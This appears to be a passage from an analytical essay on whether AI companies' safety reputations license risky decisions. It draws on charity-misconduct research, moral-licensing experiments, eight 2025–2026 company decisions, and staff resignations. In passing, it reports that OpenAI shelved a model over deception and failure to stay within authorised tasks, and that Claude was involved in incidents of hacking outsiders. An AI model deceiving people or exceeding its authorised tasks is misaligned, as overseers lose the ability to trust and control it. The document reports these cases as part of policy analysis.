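Both insurance and licensing can lead to good works followed by harm. But an executive who uses good works as insurance already expects the harm, so cancelling the good works might not prevent it. With licensing, cancelling them should make the harm less likely. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know what executives expected when they approved the good works, which company ratings don't record.

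An AI company that plans to train a more dangerous model has good reason to write a stricter safety framework first, either to gain goodwill or to prepare responsibly for a risk it knows about.

Kotchen and Moon could at least compare thousands of companies with their own past conduct, but there are so few frontier AI companies that an effect as small as 0.10 would probably go undetected even if their behaviour were measured perfectly.

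### How charities explain their own misconduct

Charities are a useful comparison for AI companies with a founding mission, because their staff often join to do good. For *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior*, De Bruin Cardoso, Russell and colleagues (2023) interviewed 34 staff and volunteers from nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) around the world. Interviewees described 151 cases of unethical behaviour, of 17 types, including discrimination, abuse and financial mismanagement. Corrupt recruitment, such as hiring friends or relatives, was the most common type and came up in 47 per cent of the interviews.

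The researchers linked 139 of the cases, or 92 per cent, to what they call the NGO halo effect, in which people glorify their organisation's mission, morals or members. To create a halo, people have to idealise a charity so much that they put it ahead of other considerations, not just believe that it does good work. *Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness* (2024) sets out three ways this can lead to misconduct. The table applies them to Alder, the invented AI company from earlier sections.

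| Mechanism | Reasoning | Share of cases | Possible example at Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The mission justifies the means | 22% | Staff hide a bad test result so that a careful company can stay ahead of its rivals |
| Moral superiority | Our morals outrank the rules | 25% | The chief executive ignores the framework, trusting their own conscience more |
| Moral naivety | Good people need no checks | 45% | Nobody asks whether a colleague really ran the tests |

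Only moral superiority comes close to licensing in the strict sense, and only in some cases. A charity director who thinks "after all I have done for this cause, the expenses policy hardly applies to me" is using past good deeds as a licence. A director who breaks the policy because they think it is morally wrong might have done so without any earlier good deeds, so that case is not licensing. Even if every case of moral superiority were licensing, licensing would account for only about 38 of the 151.

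People who use moral justification excuse misconduct by the good it might achieve. Someone could justify falsifying a report to keep a donor on their first day at a charity, before they had any good deeds to draw on. The mission argument at AI companies is also based on future good.

Moral naivety mostly concerns the people who should have been checking. A manager who excuses a colleague's odd expenses because of their good record shows observer licensing, which means judging someone leniently because of their past good acts. But if a charity has never written a code of conduct because everyone there seems decent, a wrongdoer may have found an easy opportunity without feeling that past good acts entitled them to take it.

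These differences affect what a charity or an AI company should do about misconduct. Reminding people to be humble might help with moral superiority but would do little about missing checks. Someone who sincerely believes the mission justifies a false report may need a rule that applies however good the cause. De Bruin Cardoso and colleagues also found that moral justification contributed to covering up misconduct, so an organisation that relies on its most committed staff to report problems may hear about fewer of them.

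### What the interviews and surveys leave open

The 92 per cent figure depends heavily on how the researchers classified the cases. They had already proposed the halo effect as an explanation, and its three mechanisms are broad. For example, a manager at an ordinary car dealership might hire a cousin without checking references because the family seems trustworthy. The same decision at a charity could count as moral naivety.

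A fairer test would collect cases of misconduct from both charities and ordinary businesses, remove anything that identified the organisation, and ask people who didn't know the theory to look for the three mechanisms. If they found them in 90 per cent of the business cases too, a charitable mission would explain little. The test would also need to include charities whose staff idealise the mission but behave well. De Bruin Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they can't show the halo was the main cause of any case.

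They followed the interviews with surveys. In 2023 they surveyed 256 charity employees, who strongly agreed that their cause was "sacred" and "extraordinarily important", according to Rotterdam School of Management's *New research reveals how charities’ moral goodness is associated with their unethical behaviour*. De Bruin Cardoso's doctoral thesis drew on two studies with 804 participants in total, according to ERIM's *Dr. E.W.M. (Isabel) de Bruin Cardoso*. *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices* describes the questionnaire that de Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein then developed to measure the halo. People who scored higher on glorifying the mission, morals or members also reported more unethical behaviour.

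The questionnaire makes the theory easier to test, because a survey could have found no link. But the link doesn't show whether staff described the cause as sacred before they bent the rules. They may have started to do so afterwards, because it made what they had done easier to accept. Surveying the same people before and after they join a charity would help to show which came first.

Anyone looking for moral licensing at AI companies faces the same classification problem. Someone who already suspects licensing can label an early release moral superiority, a missed test moral naivety, and a speech about the mission moral justification. Before drawing any conclusion, they should apply the same labels to an AI company with no safety reputation and see how many of its decisions fit just as well.

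## What AI company leaders did and said when safety and revenue conflicted

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all had to choose between a safety commitment and money, and their leaders have usually explained the choice in public. Eight such decisions between February 2025 and November 2026 are well documented. Leaders took the commercially convenient option in four and accepted a cost in the other four. Five of the eight decisions are Anthropic's, partly because its leaders write about their choices at unusual length. The eight were selected because they are well documented, so the even split isn't a reliable estimate of how often these companies choose safety.

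### Choices that brought in money or removed a limit

Google's credential was a set of AI principles it published in 2018 in response to thousands of employees who had objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. In them, the company promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google removed both promises. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". The new principles commit Google to projects whose "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks".

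The change left Google free to compete for more military work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. This contract alone can't explain why Google gave up its pledge, because it is worth less than a thousandth of Google's annual revenue, and Anthropic won one of the same size while still forbidding some military uses.

That same month, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Anthropic had refused Saudi money in 2024 on national-security grounds, and Amodei had often warned against letting authoritarian governments gain power through AI. In a memo that WIRED obtained, he estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier without that money would be "substantially harder". He called never letting a bad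 person benefit from Anthropic's success "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He admitted, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it." Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round that September.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a company that could take investment but capped investors' profits. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board. SoftBank had reserved the right to cut a planned investment in OpenAI by billions of dollars if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of the year.

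Altman had explained the plan in a letter to staff that May. He wrote that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be", and that making its services available to all of humanity would take hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions. He called the new structure "the best way for us to fulfill our mission". OpenAI had originally intended the nonprofit to give up control, but dropped that part after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The final structure therefore reflects legal pressure as well as the leaders' own values.

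Anthropic's most contested decision was to drop a commitment to pause from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version without that commitment, saying that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if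 competitors are blazing ahead" (also reported by Semafor).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains a safety roadmap, risk reports, rules for outside review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised it four more times by early July.

Anthropic's gain is hard to estimate. It kept the freedom to continue training, but nobody has shown that it was about to trigger the pause. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

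### Choices that cost money

Two days after publishing the new policy, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without a human. Amodei wrote that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, and that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) notes that Anthropic won a federal injunction in March.

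The refusal also brought in customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. Amodei could hardly have counted on this, so the losses he expected are a better guide to his choice than Anthropic's actual losses.

The two decisions came in the same week, and their timing fits more than one explanation. Standing up to the Pentagon may have made it easier for Anthropic's leaders to drop the pause, or dropping the pause may have made them keener to prove their integrity. The announcement dates don't show which decision came first, because Anthropic had been arguing with the Pentagon since January and must have drafted the new policy well before publishing it.

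That February, Anthropic also had a new class of model, Mythos, that was unusually good at hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models until June, and that Anthropic released them generally once it had stronger safeguards. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote. By October, Anthropic considered a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

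Holding back a model because of its hacking ability also advertises that ability. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's costly decisions really were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations, some of which the public couldn't see, forced several of them.

OpenAI showed restraint most clearly with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

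OpenAI gave up some revenue from a newer model, but it was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its commercial interest was also mixed, because customers don't want a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions. Unlike Anthropic with the Pentagon, OpenAI wasn't refusing something a customer wanted.

Amodei announced the last of the eight decisions on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said Anthropic would delay training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, though it came twelve days after a public statement called the company unsafe. He had argued for slowing down since September. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him saying that an extra year or two before models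 reached critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

Six weeks is much less than that, and the delay slows the whole field by even less. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the car should stop. As an illustration, he supposes six more generations of Claude, for which the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

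A company's sacrifice can differ greatly from the public's gain. A leader who tallied sacrifices might credit Anthropic with the full six weeks, even though the public gained only two or three days.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 Amodei drew up such a tally himself, after a draft law leaked. Anthropic had been circulating the draft in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only after persuading a federal court that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally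 angry".

Anthropic's draft AI bill undercut one of the company's main reasons for competing at all. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that Anthropic had long said leading in AI would give it influence in Washington, which it could use to push for adequate rules. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and wrote that it read as though business interests had won out. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others.

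Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that its draft bill left out some things the company wanted, and that the bill's damage thresholds came from California law. In the reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino also promised to revise the part about state law. Calvin objected that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He listed nine things the company had done in the past year, and Amodei answered on 21 October in a long public post.

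| Calvin's criticism | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic set up a team to design its own chips | Ordinary business |
| It made deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business |
| Claude now leads 26 per cent of its AI development tasks | Ordinary business |
| It spends huge amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business |
| It dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop | Defended as necessary flexibility |
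| It created a second, weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on models used inside the company | Defended as necessary flexibility |
| It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders came from a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later walked this back | Conceded |
| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House's superintelligence accords | Conceded |
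| It circulated the draft bill | Conceded |

Amodei added that the four items of ordinary business came before his September call to slow down. He agreed that Anthropic could have done better on the last three, all of which were things it had said or proposed to the government or the public, and he took responsibility for them. He conceded nothing about how Anthropic builds its models or how firmly its framework binds it, where a concession would have hurt the company most. The three he conceded may have been the hardest to defend, since Anthropic had already backed away from the letter and promised to rewrite part of the bill.

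He also thanked Calvin, called himself a fan of Calvin's investigative work, and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. But he disagreed with the post's main argument. He argued that much of what Calvin disliked followed from a strategy he calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises industry standards by showing that careful development is possible. In his experience, this works much better when the company is at the frontier.

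He then listed nine acts from the same year that he considered good for safety and commercially costly:

- helping to pass SB 53, California's AI safety law, when AI regulation was unpopular
- strict safeguards against biological misuse, which rivals sometimes use as a selling point against Claude
- holding back Mythos
- his essay proposing federal AI policy
- the clash with the Pentagon
- support for export controls
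- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- detailed reports on its models and their risks
- giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund

These acts, he wrote, "far outweigh the list you've made", and he was "proud of our track record".

The two lists can't be compared directly, because Amodei counted what Anthropic gave up, while Calvin mostly asked how the company's choices would affect everyone else. Some acts on Amodei's list were also clearer sacrifices than others. Refusing Chinese customers had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, by his own earlier estimate. But supporting export controls may also help the company, because they make it harder for its Chinese competitors to buy advanced chips.

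A company also can't rebut a specific complaint by listing its good deeds. In an earlier statement, which Anthropic published in October 2025, Amodei defended its models against charges of political bias and cited two outside studies that had measured bias in several companies' models. Those studies were directly relevant to the accusation. The Mythos delay can count in Anthropic's favor, but it isn't evidence about whether the draft bill would make dangerous models harder to stop.

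It was still reasonable for Amodei to reply to Calvin by weighing Anthropic's whole record. Calvin had offered nine bad acts as evidence of what sort of company Anthropic had become, and if those count as evidence, so do nine good ones. The reply would show licensing only if the good acts had made it easier to approve the draft bill or the weaker framework, and Amodei didn't write that they had. He wrote the tally after those decisions, and he didn't use the good acts to excuse the items he conceded.

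### The reasons leaders gave

Leaders gave three kinds of reasons. Some appealed to balance, setting good acts against bad ones. Some appealed to character, pointing to what sort of person or company was making the choice. Some appealed to the mission, arguing that a larger purpose required the company to compete, grow or stay ahead. Other leaders gave none of these reasons and only described a danger or a failed test.

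| Decision | Main stated reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Google drops its weapons pledge | Democracies should lead in AI | Mission |
| Anthropic seeks Gulf investment | Staying at the frontier takes capital | Mission |
| OpenAI restructures | Serving humanity takes vast sums, and OpenAI is not a normal company | Mission and character |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment | A lone pause would let careless developers set the pace | Mission |
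| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon | Conscience, and unreliable models | Character and a direct safety reason |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Cyber safeguards weren't ready | Direct safety reason |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It fell short in alignment tests | Direct safety reason |
| Anthropic delays training | Time to improve security and alignment | Direct safety reason |
| Amodei answers Calvin | Good acts outweigh bad ones, the strategy needs a frontier company, and he is proud of the record | All three |

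Leaders appealed to the mission to justify all four convenient choices and gave a direct safety reason for all four costly ones. This difference is partly expected, because a leader who is being careful can name the danger, while one who gives up a safeguard has to justify the loss by some larger benefit.

A balance of past acts appears only in the reply to Calvin. Google's new principles also mention benefits that outweigh risks, but there the company is weighing the likely effects of a single project, not its past conduct. A leader relying on moral credits would think that earlier sacrifices had earned the company some leeway, and none of the eight explanations contains that thought.

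Appeals to character are closer to moral credentials. When Altman told staff that OpenAI would never be a normal company, he was inviting them to see an ordinary share structure as better than ordinary. The claim could reassure outsiders in the same way. But appeals to character can support restraint as easily as growth. In the Pentagon dispute, Amodei cited conscience as a reason to refuse a customer and accept the loss.

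Reasons based on a company's mission, like moral justification at charities, appeal to future benefits and don't depend on a good record. Hassabis and Manyika gave reasons similar to those of Anthropic's leaders, although Google's reputation rests far less on safety. Sincere belief in the mission may be enough for leaders to excuse such decisions. White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* quotes a commentator who thinks that Anthropic's safety arguments work because the company really believes them, and that this belief "excuses decision after decision".

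Another reader might sort some of these reasons differently. The Gulf memo, for example, could count as a balance, because Amodei weighed a "real downside" against the benefits of the money. It is listed under mission here because the benefit he had in mind was staying at the frontier. A better test would have two people sort the reasons separately, without knowing which company gave them.

### Public reasons and private comfort

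The reasons leaders publish are poor evidence of how comfortable they felt with a choice, because they write for investors, customers, regulators and their own staff. When Amodei answered Calvin, Anthropic was about to file for its stock-market listing, so he had good reason to sound careful and committed to growth. The critical forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic is under strong pressure to appear to share its employees' values, because it wants to keep those employees.

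Amodei's admission of discomfort in the Gulf memo is the plainest among the eight decisions, but the memo may not be more candid just because he wrote it for colleagues. A chief executive can expect a memo to a large staff to leak, and admitting to a downside is a good way to persuade doubtful employees that their leader has thought about it. Even if "I'm not thrilled" was entirely sincere, it fits several explanations. It could be the mild discomfort expected under moral credits, or Amodei could have had no licence at all and simply thought the investment was right but unpleasant.

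Amodei has also expressed discomfort about his own power. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a television interview in which he said that AI leaders, including himself, shouldn't be the ones deciding the technology's future. A leader who feels this way may be more careful with each release, but saying so in public also adds to a reputation for care. The interview doesn't show whether he found any particular decision easy or hard.

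*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports of internal disputes. Frimpong argues that ethical oversight can lose influence under competitive pressure while it still exists on paper. That could happen whether executives felt uneasy, felt entitled or were too busy to think about it, so even a more systematic study of company documents doesn't show which was the case.

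Records from before a decision would be more useful than explanations written afterwards. Meeting minutes would be direct evidence of moral credits if they showed an executive accepting only two weeks of tests because "we held back the last one", and evidence of consistency if they showed the executive asking for extra tests because the company had promised to be careful. For the eight decisions here, the public has mostly seen what leaders wrote after deciding.

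## How staff and outside supporters judge a company with a safety reputation

A company's leaders make its decisions, but staff, investors and critics affect the consequences leaders face for them. These people may excuse doubtful decisions because of the company's good record, which psychologists call observer licensing. A safety reputation could then make the company less careful, even if its leaders never feel licensed themselves. The same reputation could make the company more careful if these people hold it to its own claims.

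### Experiments that found leniency

In *Letting people off the hook*, Effron and Monin (2010) tested when people excuse wrongdoing by someone who has previously done good. Participants were more willing to excuse sexual harassment if the offender had earlier fought drug use among teenagers. They were not more willing if the offender had earlier fought sexual harassment, because the offence then looked hypocritical.

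The results changed when the conduct was ambiguous and might not have been harassment. Participants were then more lenient toward someone who had campaigned against either harassment or drugs. They also thought the campaigner against harassment was less likely to have harassed anyone, which is how moral credentials are supposed to work. Campaigning against drugs didn't change what they thought had happened, so their leniency in that case is consistent with moral credits.

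Ran, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace*, had 355 students at Peking University read about Li, who hacked into other players' online game accounts and gave some of the accounts to friends. Half the students first read that Li had raised nearly 800,000 yuan online for earthquake victims. Their condemnation averaged 4.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.85 for the other half. The effect size was very large at 1.41, more than four times the uncorrected average in the early meta-analyses of people licensing themselves.

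In a second experiment, with 170 students, condemnation averaged 4.81 for the charitable Li, 5.71 for a Li with no history, and 5.97 for a Li who had earlier paid for fake reviews of an online shop. The last two averages did not differ significantly. Even the charitable Li's average was above the midpoint of 4, so the students still thought the hacking was wrong. Ran and colleagues see this as support for credits over credentials. But stealing accounts is hard to mistake for anything innocent, so the story was a weak test of credentials.

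In a third experiment, some of the 220 students were told that Li attended their university, and others that the victim did. Students condemned the hacking most when the victim attended their university (5.45, compared with 5.05 when Li did). But Li's charity work reduced condemnation by a similar amount in every group, so it helped Li even with students who had reason to side with the victim.

These students had nothing at stake, and judging a character in a story is much easier than judging an employer. The comparison group also knew only about Li's hacking, so any sympathetic detail might have produced some of the leniency. A neutral story about Li's hobbies would have tested that.

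### Experiments that found harsher judgement

Organisations with a good reputation can lose more trust when they do wrong. *The Moral Disillusionment Model of Organizational Transgressions* (Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments with 1,372 Americans. Participants read about GlobalDress, an invented online fashion shop that was either an ordinary business or a charity, and rated how much they trusted it before and after learning of a scandal.

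One experiment measured trust in a charity and a business after a scandal in which a supplier in Bangladesh employed 12-year-olds and abused its workers. On a seven-point scale, trust in the charity fell from 6.01 to 2.64, and trust in the business from 5.06 to 2.36. The charity lost more trust, apparently because its involvement surprised people more, but people still trusted it slightly more than the business.

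The other two experiments had a similar pattern, and the charity never ended up less trusted than the business. When the chief executive had committed fraud, the charity and the business ended up equally trusted. When directors had paid for sex on business trips to poor countries, an environmental charity ended up slightly more trusted than the business, and a charity that protects women ended up as trusted as the business.

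The findings on leniency and harshness therefore conflict less than they seem to. Ran and colleagues measured how people judged Li at the end, while Hornsey and colleagues mainly measured how far people's opinion of GlobalDress had fallen. A well-regarded organisation can lose more trust than a rival and still be trusted as much or more. The scale may also explain part of the larger fall, because once everyone's trust is near the bottom, people who started with more trust must have lost more.

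An executive deciding whether to take a risk would care about how much trust the company could lose, as well as how much it would have left. If a scandal would leave two AI companies equally distrusted, the one with a safety reputation would lose more trust, so it has more reason to avoid the scandal.

Research on hypocrisy suggests that a good reputation can sometimes be worse than none. *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy* (O'Connor, Effron and Lucas, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people thought worse of a woman for downloading music illegally if she had previously condemned the practice, but not if she had admitted at the time that she did it too. They seem to have objected to being misled about her character.

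O'Connor and colleagues showed that people can see hypocrisy even when nobody has been misled. In seven experiments, 3,468 participants judged someone who worked in an industry such as tobacco and secretly did good. A tobacco seller who gave anonymously to an anti-smoking cause seemed more hypocritical than one who gave to an anti-obesity cause, and earned less praise for the gift. Participants assumed that the anti-smoking donor was easing his conscience and felt less guilty than he should.

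AI companies that warn about AI while building it are open about doing both, which should protect them from complaints that they are hiding something. They are more exposed to suspicion about their motives. Safety research at a company that builds risky models resembles an anti-smoking donation from a tobacco seller, so observers may suspect that it mainly helps the staff feel better. A gift to a children's hospital might attract less suspicion, even though it would not make the models safer.

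### When to expect each reaction

The table applies these findings to Alder, the invented AI company with a safety framework.

| What observers learn about Alder | Expected reaction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It underpaid its cleaners | Some leniency | The wrong has nothing to do with safety |
| It released a model after two weeks of tests, under a framework that says tests "normally" take four | Some leniency | The decision could be a sound exception, and the framework makes that easier to believe |
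| It skipped tests it had promised never to skip | Little or no leniency, and perhaps a harsher judgement | An obvious breach on safety looks hypocritical |
| One manager hid a failed test from the board | A smaller loss of trust than if the board had known | People blame the organisation less for one person's secret |

Observers may disagree about which row applies. An engineer who knows that the missing tests covered biological weapons may see a broken promise where a customer sees a reasonable exception. Staff are therefore probably harder to reassure than the public, unless loyalty or money affects their judgment.

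### Coxon's resignation and the replies to it

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

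As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, though he did not claim it was fake. He said that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. This reasoning is close to the mission argument, which Coxon had stopped accepting.

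Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that "Anthropic is trying its best", but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, as the blogger paddo (2026) records in *I Agree With Jacob*.

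Hubinger and Coxon therefore agreed about much of the risk, but Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. "Trying its best" is a judgement about Anthropic's intentions. The company's record can support that judgement, but good intentions don't make a plan adequate. If Hubinger's trust in those intentions makes it easier for him to accept the lack of a plan, that would be a form of observer licensing. He may also stay because he can do more useful research inside the company than outside it, whatever its motives. His short posts don't show whether either explanation is right.

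### Joining despite doubts

In the autumn of 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He explained his choice in detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he gives a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence.

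He joined Anthropic because he thought the job might be the best way for him to help, and because he believed, without much confidence, that the world was better off with the company than without it. Its attitude to safety made him more comfortable there than he would have been at some of its competitors.

Carlsmith's comments on Anthropic's past show how hard it is to tell leniency from fair judgement. Some early investors apparently believed that Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, but it later did push the frontier. Carlsmith thinks a broken commitment would count against the company. But he points out that Anthropic had made sacrifices to hold back, and concludes that its reluctance was genuine. He argues that giving up such reluctance is different from breaking a promise. He had not looked into the details of complaints that Anthropic had weakened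 its safety framework, but thought its choices were plausibly reasonable.

Someone with a lower opinion of Anthropic might have given it less benefit of the doubt. But a costly act of restraint is evidence of sincerity, and Carlsmith also criticized the company. He called its former use of secret non-disparagement agreements bad, and said he was wary of relying on it to do the right thing when that would be very expensive. He wrote this before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

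He worried that joining would make Anthropic look more trustworthy than he thought it was, and published the post partly to prevent that. His conditions for leaving included finding that he could no longer write publicly in the way he wanted and concluding that the job had been a mistake.

### Staff who treat the record as a standard

Another Anthropic employee, who joined in 2021, wrote down some conditions for quitting before starting the job and added others later. The conditions include a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which elects most of the board) without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to count salary or pledged donations as a reason to stay.

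Writing such conditions down early makes it harder to excuse each small step later. But the employee tied one of them to a policy that Anthropic can rewrite. After the company removed its commitment to pause, a critic asked what would count as a violation if leaders could change any rule that became too burdensome. A condition such as "I will leave if Anthropic trains a model that it cannot adequately secure" would be harder to get around, because it would still apply if the policy changed.

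In May 2024 about 200 staff at Google DeepMind, roughly 5 per cent of the division, signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations, TIME reported that August. They argued that such work went against Google's AI principles and harmed its position as a leader in responsible AI. They were judging Google by its own principles, but Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons from those principles in February 2025.

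Jan Leike, a well-known researcher, resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's team working on how to control superhuman AI. He judged the company by the safety commitments it had made, writing that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he joined Anthropic, a rival with a stronger safety reputation. A resignation like this can hurt one company and add to another's safety credentials.

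The following month, 13 current and former AI company employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published a letter asking for protection when they raised concerns about risk. Neel Nanda, one of the Google DeepMind signatories, said he had nothing to warn about at his employer but thought any company building such technology should have to earn the public's trust. So someone can ask for stronger checks without having lost confidence in the company.

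| Person or group | Reassurance from the company's record | Use of the record as a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | The company is trying its best | Said publicly that it had no plan for superintelligence |
| Carlsmith | Its attitude to safety is better than some rivals' | Criticised some of its past conduct and named conditions for leaving |
| The employee who joined in 2021 | Strongly defends the company, citing private information | Wrote down in advance what would justify quitting |
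| Google DeepMind letter | Little visible | Asked Google to follow its own principles |
| Leike | Little visible at OpenAI, though he then chose Anthropic | Left over OpenAI's safety priorities |
| Coxon | None visible | Judged both companies irresponsible and left |

Several people have both trusted a company and been angry with it, which neither moral licensing nor consistency would predict on its own. Someone may be willing to work at a company because they trust its intentions, and still get angry when it doesn't live up to them because they care about those intentions.

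As Anthropic grows, newer staff may share its good reputation without knowing enough about its old promises to notice when one changes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most early employees came from the AI safety community, but that the company now employs more than 5,000 people. Three former employees and two others familiar with the company told her that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

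### Supporters outside the companies

Anthropic's safety reputation also attracted recruits and outside money. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation for people who want to do good, has kept recommending jobs there, though mostly ones related to safety. Recommending a job on Anthropic's alignment team doesn't mean approving of everything the company does, but readers who see the company on a list of ways to do good may take it as approval. Carlsmith worried that people would interpret his own move the same way.

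Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, was one of Anthropic's first investors. He has since defended the investment by arguing that the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He accepted that investors known for caring about safety might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. He also pointed out that his charitable giving depends on his wealth, so profits from AI companies can pay for safety work.

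Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought would increase the danger. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. People who expect that owning shares would make them more lenient can decline to invest, but they give up any influence or money the shares would have brought.

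Investing in Anthropic and donating the profits could help even if the company behaved badly, as long as it would have raised the money anyway. Tallinn's argument therefore doesn't depend on excusing anything Anthropic has done. But the charities that Tallinn supports would benefit from Anthropic's commercial success, so they may hesitate to criticise the company.

### The November 2026 statement

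Some people in the AI safety community now criticize Anthropic as harshly as they do any of its rivals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They wrote that the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and accused it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

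The organisers say that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. They singled out Anthropic because, in their view, only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political gain. O'Connor and colleagues would expect this kind of complaint, because the signatories think Anthropic enjoys a moral benefit it hasn't earned. A company without that reputation could have done the same things without attracting this charge.

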